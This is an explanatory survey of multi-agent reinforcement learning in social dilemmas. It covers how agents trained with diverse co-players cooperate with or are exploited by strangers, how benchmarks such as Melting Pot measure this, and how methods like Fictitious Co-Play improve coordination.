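# Cooperation and exploitability in agents trained with diverse co-players

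## Social dilemmas, training populations and the two failures

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents range from small neural networks that steer a figure across a grid to large language models that play text games. An agent's co-players are the other agents in its game; in a two-player game, the co-player is usually called a partner. An agent that has trained with only a few co-players may do badly with a new one, so researchers now train agents with varied populations, hoping that the experience will carry over to unfamiliar co-players.

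That hope is better justified in some games than in others. When all players share one reward, the agent needs to be competent and adaptable. When interests partly conflict, it can fail with a stranger in two opposite ways. It can defect against a partner that would have cooperated, so that both lose, or keep cooperating with a partner that takes the gains and returns nothing.

### Shared and mixed interests

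*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides multi-agent problems by their rewards. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward, as when two cooks in a simulated kitchen score together for each dish they serve. In a zero-sum game such as Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, which lies between these extremes, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

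In a common-payoff game, a partner may be clumsy or used to different conventions, but it cannot exploit the agent, because it cannot raise its own reward without raising the agent's by the same amount. Such games are rare outside the laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed-motive, and predicts that AI agents that serve their users well will likewise both cooperate and compete with each other.

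The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values, as does later work such as *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015). Other papers use different numbers in the same order. If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better for each player whatever the other does. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing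 its own move alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that, for this argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about how the other reasons.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting, greed and fear, both of which are present in the prisoner's dilemma. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (5 against 3 in the table). Fear is present when defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (1 against 0).

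In Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together. If one leaves to catch a hare, that hunter earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both leave, they earn 1 each. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and cooperating is the better choice whenever the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

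In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and the only motive to defect is greed. If both swerve, each earns 3. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both earn 0. Defecting, which here means not swerving, is the better choice only if the partner will probably swerve. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever a player believes about the partner.

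Leibo and colleagues call all three games social dilemmas. Only the prisoner's dilemma meets a stricter definition of a social dilemma as a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate.

### What repetition makes possible

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its move on what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection it defects for the rest of the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described grim trigger in comments on one of the first prisoner's dilemma experiments, in the early 1950s, and noted that it is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end.

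Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when δ is at least 1/2, which means an expected length of at least two rounds. Tit-for-tat needs somewhat longer games to sustain cooperation, because it resumes cooperating after its partner does. A partner can therefore alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. This stops being more profitable than steady cooperation only when δ reaches 2/3, or three expected rounds.

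The game's open end matters because if both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Experimenters often fix the number of rounds anyway. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

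Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Always defecting is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, since a player can do no better against a partner that always defects. Infinitely many other equilibria lie between that and full cooperation. Which one a pair of learners reaches depends on how they learn and from whom, and the theory does not predict it.

### Learning from co-players

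A reinforcement-learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the total reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate, while policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Neither method favors cooperation itself, so an agent that learns to cooperate does so because cooperation brought more reward with the co-players it had.

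The choice of co-players is part of the training design. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or of its current training group. In population training, it trains against co-players drawn from a pool of differing policies. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built populations of 30 agents and drew five of them for each episode. They observed that most earlier work on mixed-motive games had used self-play or fixed groups, so agents met very similar policies throughout. A large pool does not guarantee variety, since thirty agents with the same motives and training can end up much alike. Weis and colleagues introduced variety more directly by having agents play half their episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. The agents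 received no label identifying which kind of partner they had.

Training that works well pushes an agent towards a best response, the policy that earns the agent the most given how its co-players behave. The best response is to always defect against a partner that always defects, and to cooperate with tit-for-tat in a long game. For a pool of co-players, it is the policy with the highest average payoff across all members, which may include working out during the game which sort of partner the agent has. Whether the best response is cooperative therefore depends on which co-players are in the pool, not just on how varied they are.

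### Why independent learners usually end in defection

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each improve its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested such independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs the learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost pure mutual defection. Agents whose updates took account of the partner's next learning step averaged −1.06, close to full mutual cooperation, mostly by playing tit-for-tat.

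Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) explain why in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. In their game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. A player's strategy is defined by p, the probability of cooperating after its partner has cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after its partner has defected. The difference r = p − q measures the player's reciprocity. When an agent cooperates a little more often, each extra act costs it c, and its partner's cooperation rises by r times as much, which is worth br per act. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff only if the partner's r exceeds c/b. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1/2, the partner must be more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If p and q are both random, only about one strategy in eight is that reciprocal.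 An agent surrounded by untrained partners earns more by cooperating less, and as it reciprocates less, the others lose their incentive to cooperate with it.

*Learned Collusion* (2023) finds that two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma have difficulty leaving defection once it has set in. When an agent's partner mostly defects, occasionally trying cooperation only confirms that defecting is better. The pair escaped fairly often in the simulations, but the disorganised period that followed could last long enough to lower both agents' estimates of cooperation's value, sending them back into another long phase of defection.

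Similar failures occur in richer games. Leibo and colleagues put two independent learners in Gathering, a grid world where players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they fired less when apples were plentiful. McKee and colleagues used Cleanup, in which apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Populations of selfish agents earned a mean collective return of −9.9, compared with 563.8 for populations of altruistic agents. Weis and colleagues' agents also collapsed into mutual defection when the fixed strategies were removed and each agent trained only against another learner.

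Selfish learning does not always end in defection. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can lead away from permanent defection. Wolfe and Plotkin also found cooperation in a simulated population of 2,500 agents when learning rates varied. The population ended in always-defect when all agents had the same learning rate, but when rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Forgiveness collapsed early in both cases, but in the varied population the slow learners were still likely to return cooperation, so cooperating with them was advantageous. Selfish learning can therefore produce cooperation if enough partners reciprocate during learning, and a varied training pool might supply such partners.

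### Three ways to meet a stranger

According to Du and colleagues, an agent that meets unfamiliar partners in a mixed-motive game must reciprocate with those inclined to cooperate and resist those that try to exploit it. An agent trained with varied co-players may cooperate conditionally with a stranger, defect against it, or let the stranger exploit it. The table shows the purest form of each outcome over six rounds, with C for cooperate, D for defect, and the agent's moves and points listed first.

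| Agent | With a tit-for-tat partner | Points | With a partner that always defects | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator (tit-for-tat) | CCCCCC / CCCCCC | 18, 18 | CDDDDD / DDDDDD | 5, 10 |
| Defector | DDDDDD / CDDDDD | 10, 5 | DDDDDD / DDDDDD | 6, 6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | CCCCCC / CCCCCC | 18, 18 | CCCCCC / DDDDDD | 0, 30 |

The defector beats its tit-for-tat partner by 10 points to 5, but it could have scored 18 by cooperating. The unconditional cooperator does well until it meets a defector, which scores 30 points while the cooperator scores none. Against a defector, the conditional cooperator loses points by cooperating in the first round and loses little after that.

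Testing with one partner is not enough to tell these agents apart. With tit-for-tat, the conditional and unconditional cooperators play the same moves. With a constant defector, the conditional cooperator differs from the defector only in the first round. The agents differ in disposition, meaning how their policies respond to different partners, and a cooperation rate measured with one partner or averaged over many can hide this difference. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that in games like Gathering, cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy, comes in degrees, and does not show in any single action.

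Wolfe and Plotkin's degree of reciprocity, r, measures this difference. Tit-for-tat has r = 1. Always-cooperate and always-defect both have r = 0 because neither reacts to what the partner does, although their cooperation rates are 100% and 0%. Conversely, in a pool made up equally of constant cooperators and constant defectors, an agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 has the same 50% cooperation rate as one that cooperates half the time whatever its partner does. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a constant defector earns 1.4 points per round from the first agent and 3 from the second, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

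A high cooperation rate in self-play is especially weak evidence. If two copies of an agent cooperate in nearly every round, they almost never face a partner that has just defected, so training does little to shape how they respond to defection. The value of p will be close to 1, but q could be almost anything. The training record looks the same whether the agent would retaliate at once or tolerate defection indefinitely, and the difference appears only when a partner from outside the training group defects.

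## How cooperation with strangers and exploitability are measured

Testing how an agent treats strangers requires co-players it did not train with and a way to score the results. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) provided both through Melting Pot, a suite of multi-player games with ready-made test co-players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Its main score is the reward the tested agents earn, so it doesn't measure what happens to their co-players. Other researchers use fixed test partners, specially trained adversaries and worst-case calculations, each of which detects only some failures.

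### The Melting Pot protocol

Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of trained agents, called bots, that fill some of the player positions. The agents under test form the focal population.

Researchers may train the focal population on the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but never with the bots. For each test episode, the protocol draws some players at random from the focal population and the rest from the background population. The agents' networks no longer change during testing, although an agent with a memory can still adjust to what it sees within the episode. Because the agents already know the substrate, a drop in performance should come from the unfamiliar co-players.

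The score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal players:

focal per-capita return = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here m is the number of focal players, cᵢ is 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a bot, and E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected total reward in an episode, averaged over the random draws of agents and bots. If two focal players earn 10 and 20 while three bots earn 40 each, the score is 15, because the bots' rewards do not count.

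Because the protocol draws each focal player independently, a population cannot rely on a fixed division of labor. If one agent in seven had learned to clean the river in Cleanup and the others only harvested apples, many test groups would contain no cleaner.

Visitor-mode scenarios have more bots than focal players and test whether a newcomer can work out the local conventions and act on them. In resident mode the focal players are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. A resident score depends largely on how the focal players treat each other, so it is weaker evidence of how they treat outsiders. Leibo and colleagues also included a universalization mode, which has no bots and fills every position with copies of one agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that leaves the cleaning to others may do well as a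 visitor among cleaners, but a group of its copies will starve because none of them cleans.

In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players move around a map picking up "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, then fire a beam at another player to trigger a round with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. A player's probability of cooperating is the share of its tokens that are "cooperate" tokens. Everyone starts with one of each kind, so a player that has picked up four more "cooperate" tokens cooperates with probability 5/6. If its partner holds the opposite mix, the first player gets about 0.7 points and the partner about 4.0. Agents can therefore cooperate to different degrees, and they have to learn which tokens count as cooperating.

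### How the test bots are built

Leibo and colleagues build each bot by deciding how it should behave and training it with a reward that will produce that behavior, such as points for picking up "defect" tokens. The bots have an easier learning problem than the focal agents because they are rewarded directly for the intended behavior. When no single reward is enough, the researchers train a network to pursue any of several goals on command and write a short script that switches between them. One such bot cleans the river in Cleanup only while others are cleaning.

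The bots then train, often alongside agents that receive the game's real reward and so are likely to resemble the future focal agents. Finally, the designers watch each candidate bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

The two-player prisoner's dilemma has ten scenarios. Some partners nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, with or without occasional random defections, or defect permanently after the agent defects once or twice. One cooperates for a while and then starts defecting. The most demanding partners defect until the agent punishes them, and play tit-for-tat after that. To do well with these partners, an agent must retaliate and then cooperate again.

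The score rewards exploitation in scenarios with the unconditional cooperators. Agapiou and colleagues note that an agent scores highest against them by defecting throughout, although it cannot know in advance that it has met one.

### From returns to scores

A return of 40 may be excellent in one scenario and dismal in another. To make scenarios comparable, Melting Pot rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The intended endpoints are a random agent, which ignores what it sees, and an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps:

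score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (exploiter's return − random agent's return)

An exploiter does not necessarily take advantage of anyone. With a tit-for-tat bot, the most profitable thing it could learn is to cooperate.

The endpoints of the scoring scale are sometimes unreliable. In several scenarios, including one in Cleanup, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Some bots were too strong for a beginner to learn against, and in games that need cooperation, selfish training held the exploiters back. A weak exploiter lowers the top of the scale, which makes every other agent look better. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored all the trained ones because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

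The result can be quite misleading in Coins, a two-player game. As *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes it, a player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points. Mutual defection yields about zero, while random play yields a large negative return, so the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested all scored well, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random agent earned −100 and the exploiter earned 20 (invented figures), a pair of defectors earning 0 would score 0.83.

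### Why an agent's own return is not enough

A deeper problem would remain even with better endpoints. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three equally common partners: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a tit-for-tat player. The table gives the agent's points first and the partner's second. The "tester" defects for the first two rounds to see how its partner reacts, then cooperates with tit-for-tat and keeps defecting against the other two.

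| Agent | With always-cooperate | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | Agent's average | Partners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 500, 0 | 100, 100 | 104, 99 | 234.7 | 66.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300, 300 | 99, 104 | 300, 300 | 233.0 | 234.7 |
| Always cooperate | 300, 300 | 0, 500 | 300, 300 | 200.0 | 366.7 |
| Tester | 500, 0 | 100, 100 | 297, 297 | 299.0 | 132.3 |

The defector's own return is slightly higher than the conditional cooperator's, a difference that a noisy experiment would show as a tie. Their partners' returns, however, differ by a factor of more than three. The tester, which reciprocates only with partners that can punish it, scores highest.

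The near-tie also depends on the mix of partners. In a pool of 30 with ten of each kind, replacing one unconditional cooperator with a tit-for-tat player lowers the defector's average to 221.5 and leaves tit-for-tat's at 233.0. The designer of the test population can therefore decide which disposition scores higher.

Leibo and colleagues propose the background population's per-capita return as a second measure, partly because it may indicate how agents would affect people. They also measure how evenly the bots' gains are spread, from 0, where one bot takes everything, to 1, where all gain equally. In Chicken, agents trained to maximize the group's reward greatly raised the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because only some bots found a cooperator to exploit. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues report in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024) that entries with high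 focal returns often left the background population badly off.

A high background return doesn't prove good conduct either. In the example, the unconditional cooperator's partners earn the most because the defector among them takes 500 points from it. Averages therefore need to be broken down by partner, which a response curve does by plotting the agent's cooperation rate against its partner's behavior. With the three partners above, tit-for-tat cooperates in 100%, 1% and 100% of rounds, the tester in 0%, 0% and 98%, and the constant agents at the same rate with everyone. Against partners that cooperate at random with a fixed probability, tit-for-tat's curve rises in step with that probability, while a constant agent's is flat.

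Other measures concern particular acts. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language-model agents, includes an exploit rate (how often an agent takes advantage of a cooperative move) and a check for defection in the last round. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) measures how evenly agents share the work that benefits the group, which exposes free riders that a total reward would hide.

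### Fixed probe partners

A simpler test than Melting Pot's mixed scenarios pits the agent against a few strategies whose behavior is known exactly. Lerer and Peysakhovich compute three numbers from such matches. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average reward of an agent of type X with a partner of type Y, and S₂(X, Y) the partner's average reward. C is a pure cooperator and D a pure defector.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X): how well the agent does with a copy of itself.
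- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D): how much it loses to a defector, compared with defecting itself.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D): how much better off a partner is if it cooperates with the agent than if it defects.

The table shows these measures for the 100-round prisoner's dilemma and gives Lerer and Peysakhovich's own results for Coins. Their reciprocating agent estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperative play, then defects long enough to cancel that gain.

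| Game and strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate | 300 | −100 | −200 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: always defect | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | 300 | −1 | 196 |
| Coins: trained to cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Coins: trained selfishly | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Coins: reciprocating agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Coins: grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

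Together, the three numbers distinguish dispositions that the average return does not. Only the reciprocators have a positive IncentC. Grim trigger is a conditional cooperator in theory, but in Coins it scores as a defector. It treated any action other than the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen as a betrayal, so it stopped cooperating even with a copy of itself.

Fixed partners also make comparisons fair, since every agent faces the same behavior. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 of them for this reason, including one that does the opposite of the model's last move and one that punishes with increasingly long runs of defection. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, uses 240 classical strategies and also switches the partner's strategy mid-game to see how quickly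 a model detects the change. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the payoff for each pairing of its trained agents with cooperating, defecting and reciprocating partners.

Fixed probes reveal only the weaknesses that their designers thought to test for. Consider an agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row. Over 100 rounds, it earns 300 points with an unconditional cooperator, 98 with an unconditional defector and 300 with tit-for-tat, almost the same scores as tit-for-tat would earn. But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers retaliation, and earns 400 points while the agent earns 150.

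*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable case, comparing two kinds of agent trained to reciprocate in a small version of Coins. POLA agents learn by anticipating a few of their partner's learning steps, while BRS agents train against a partner that approximates a best response. Against a constant defector, POLA agents averaged −0.03 and BRS agents −0.11, compared with −0.31 for an unconditional cooperator, so POLA agents seem harder to exploit on this test. A second test used a partner that simulates the agent's reactions before choosing each move. This partner cooperated fully with BRS agents, but against POLA agents it sometimes defected and earned more than full cooperation would have given it.

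### Training an adversary against the frozen agent

Researchers can look for a partner that exploits an agent by freezing the agent's policy and training a new learner to maximize its own reward against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that freezing the agent turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard reinforcement learning can tackle. When Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in Coins, new selfish learners learned to exploit the purely cooperative agent and to cooperate with the reciprocating one.

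The adversary may earn a lot in a mixed-motive game simply because both sides cooperate, so the natural benchmark for its earnings is mutual cooperation, worth 300 points in the 100-round example. A perfect adversary could earn 500 against an unconditional cooperator, 402 against the agent that waits for two defections, and 302 against tit-for-tat, where the only profitable defection is in the last round. It could earn only 100 against an unconditional defector. The defector therefore does better on this test than any reciprocator, so cooperation must be measured separately.

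An agent that withstands one adversary may still lose to a better one. Exploitability is measured here by what the best possible adversary would earn, so *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) treats a trained adversary's result as a lower bound. Timbers and colleagues show how loose this bound can be, using simple poker players whose exact weaknesses they could calculate. Their learned adversary won 99% of the available profit against a player that acts at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. An older search method with hand-written poker rules won 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls.

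An adversary's seat in the game can also matter. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate adversary for each seat against frozen copies of a liar's poker agent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that in games with many players, a group can resist adversaries without playing well, for example by following prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who departs from them.

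Timbers and colleagues suggest recording how much training an adversary needs as well as how much it wins. A strong chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns can both lose every game to a perfect opponent, but an adversary would need far more training to learn to beat the strong program.

### Worst-case loss

A spiteful partner can do more damage than a profit-seeking adversary. Against tit-for-tat, a profit-seeking adversary will mostly cooperate, whereas a spiteful partner would defect throughout and accept a lower reward itself. The worst-case approach measures the most harm any partner could do to the agent.

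The yardstick is the security value, which *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) defines as the payoff a player can guarantee itself by playing defensively. For an agent with policy π facing a partner with policy σ:

security value = max over π of (min over σ of the agent's return)

worst-case loss of π = security value − (min over σ of the return of π)

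In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects gets at least 1 point per round, and exactly 1 if its partner also always defects. The security value over 100 rounds is therefore 100. The table shows both the worst-case loss and the outcome against the most profitable adversary.

| Agent | Best adversary earns | Agent earns against it | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 500 | 0 | 100 |
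| Retaliates after two defections | 402 | 147 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 302 | 297 | 1 |
| Always defect | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The agent that retaliates only after two defections looks almost perfectly safe when measured by worst-case loss, but a partner can score nearly three times as much as the agent. That match doesn't count as a loss under this measure because the agent's score of 147 is still more than it could have guaranteed itself.

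Worst-case loss also doesn't count the gains an agent forgoes. Always defecting has no worst-case loss, but it gives up two thirds of what mutual cooperation would bring. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) argues that playing for the best guaranteed payoff is reasonable in two-player zero-sum games but is likely to be far too conservative elsewhere. Some theorists therefore combine a safety requirement with others. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) describes a standard that also requires an agent to respond near-optimally to a chosen set of partners and play efficiently with copies of itself.

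In game-playing research, "exploitability" usually refers to a different quantity. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for n players with joint policy π, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff:

exploitability of π = (1/n) Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

The term in brackets is what player i could gain by switching to its best response while the others (written −i) keep their policies. The total is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In the 100-round game, this exploitability is 200 for a pair of unconditional cooperators, 2 for a pair of tit-for-tat players and 0 for a pair of unconditional defectors. A low value can therefore occur with either permanent mutual defection or stable cooperation.

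### What "held-out" guarantees

All tests with unfamiliar partners depend on the partners being new to the agent. A held-out partner never appeared in training, but it may behave much like partners that did. An agent trained with partners whose cooperation probabilities vary at random will have played many near-copies of tit-for-tat, so a match with tit-for-tat tests little beyond what the agent already practiced. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a population trained by self-play can do well in Melting Pot only if it has already explored behavior similar to that of the bots it is tested with.

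Test scenarios can also resemble the public ones because the same people designed both. In the contest that Trivedi and colleagues describe, entrants could study 22 public scenarios, including the code and the properties of the bots. The organizers then built 51 hidden scenarios by the same methods, deliberately making them similar in kind to the public ones, and later concluded that the two sets were more alike than they had expected. Entrants also spent ten days testing agents on 12 of the hidden scenarios and revising the agents based on their scores, so nearly a quarter of the final test had already influenced the entries, even though no agent had trained on it.

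It is even harder to establish that a partner is new to a language model. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and other classical strategies appear in decades of published work, which the models' training text probably includes. A model that does well against all 240 of Singh's strategies may have learned to respond to strangers, or it may recognize a famous strategy and recall the recommended reply. Testing models with partners that use unpublished strategies, in games without familiar names, would help distinguish these explanations.

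A trained adversary is new in a stronger sense, since it does not exist until the agent's training is over, but it can still play like the agent. The adversary in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* started as a copy of the agent, which made training simpler but may have biased its search towards similar play. A failure to exploit the agent would be more convincing evidence of its robustness if several adversaries started from different points, including some built by people who had no part in designing the agent.

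## What training with varied partners achieves when rewards are shared

Population training has succeeded most clearly in common-payoff games, where strangers fail mostly because they misunderstand each other or lack skill. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a partner without practicing together first.

### Conventions that outsiders do not share

Suppose two players who cannot talk play ten rounds of a matching game. In each round, both choose between meeting places A and B, and each gets 1 point if their choices match and 0 if they do not. In self-play, two learners earn points where they happen to meet early on, so both choose that place more often, until they meet there every time. Another pair may settle on the other place.

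Each player scores 10 with its own training partner, but a player that learned to choose A scores 0 with one that learned to choose B. If half of all training runs settle on A and half on B, players from different runs average 5, the same as if they chose at random. The choice of place is a convention that earns reward only because the partner follows it too.

When the pool contains both kinds of partner, the agent instead does best to guess in the first round and then copy its partner's last choice. The table gives average points over ten rounds.

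| Agent | With an A player | With a B player | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Guesses, then copies the partner's last choice | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Guesses, then changes place half the time after a miss | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If two agents that copy their partner's last choice pick different places in the first round, they swap places in every later round and never meet. Changing place only half the time solves this, but it scores half a point less with partners that never move. Training only with such partners therefore does not encourage this strategy.

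Most experiments use Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks share the reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with copies of themselves and drastically worse when paired with a network that imitated human players. Researchers now often use cross-play to measure this drop with unfamiliar partners. They train several agents by the same method from different random seeds, pair agents from different runs, and compare these pairs' scores with those each agent gets with its own training partner or a copy of itself.

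### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple remedy called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 partners separately in self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save a copy, or checkpoint, of each partner before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
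3. Freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it at random.

The new agent learns a best response to the pool. If J(π, πₖ) is the return of policy π with partner πₖ, training maximizes the average over all K = 96 partners:

average return of π = (1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

Partners from different seeds follow different conventions, and the checkpoints provide different levels of skill without extra training. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them, and its network's memory lets it do so within an episode. Training all 32 partners together would make them too similar, since in a common-payoff game each partner gains by playing the way the others do.

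Strouse and colleagues tested the agents in five kitchens with three kinds of held-out partner: a network that imitated human players, self-play agents from new seeds, and untrained networks. Fictitious Co-Play beat ordinary self-play and joint training of a population. It also beat training with an imitation of a human player, even when the test partner was such an imitation. The table shows how many soups the two players delivered per episode when the researchers changed the pool.

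| Held-out partner | Full pool | Final checkpoints only | Final checkpoints, varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Much of the benefit came from the less skilled partners. Thirty-two experts were a poor substitute, even though their conventions may have differed, and varying their network designs recovered only part of the lost benefit. The result with untrained networks is the least surprising, because the full pool already contained 32 of them.

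The advantage also held with human partners. In an online study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute episodes with a mixture of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and participants preferred that agent to every alternative. It also used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one.

### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

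An agent can fail with a new partner even when their conventions do not clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob must then guess the animal. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even reveals the answer whichever button Alice pressed, so Bob could work with any Alice. Yet Bobs trained in self-play failed with new Alices because each had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with all the new Alices.

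The same weakness explains much of why agents from different training runs score poorly together in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when such agents played together (cross-play), then used them as starting points for further self-play. Although no agent trained with an agent from another run, the average cross-play score in the Counter Circuit kitchen rose from 59 to 140, while the score with the agent's own partner rose from 163 to 184. In Forced Coordination, the cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents earned with their own partners.

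Fictitious Co-Play's early checkpoints may have helped for the same reason, because unskilled partners create situations that two experts never reach. Its success in the original Overcooked is therefore weaker evidence that it can handle clashing conventions. Gessler and colleagues built harder kitchens in which cooks see only part of the room and may not know the recipe. Some require partners to settle on a convention while they play.

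### Varying the tasks as well as the partners

Varying the task can also give agents varied experience. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in a constant stream of new kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷. They excluded the five standard kitchens from this training. For comparison, they trained other agents in each standard kitchen, using Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions.

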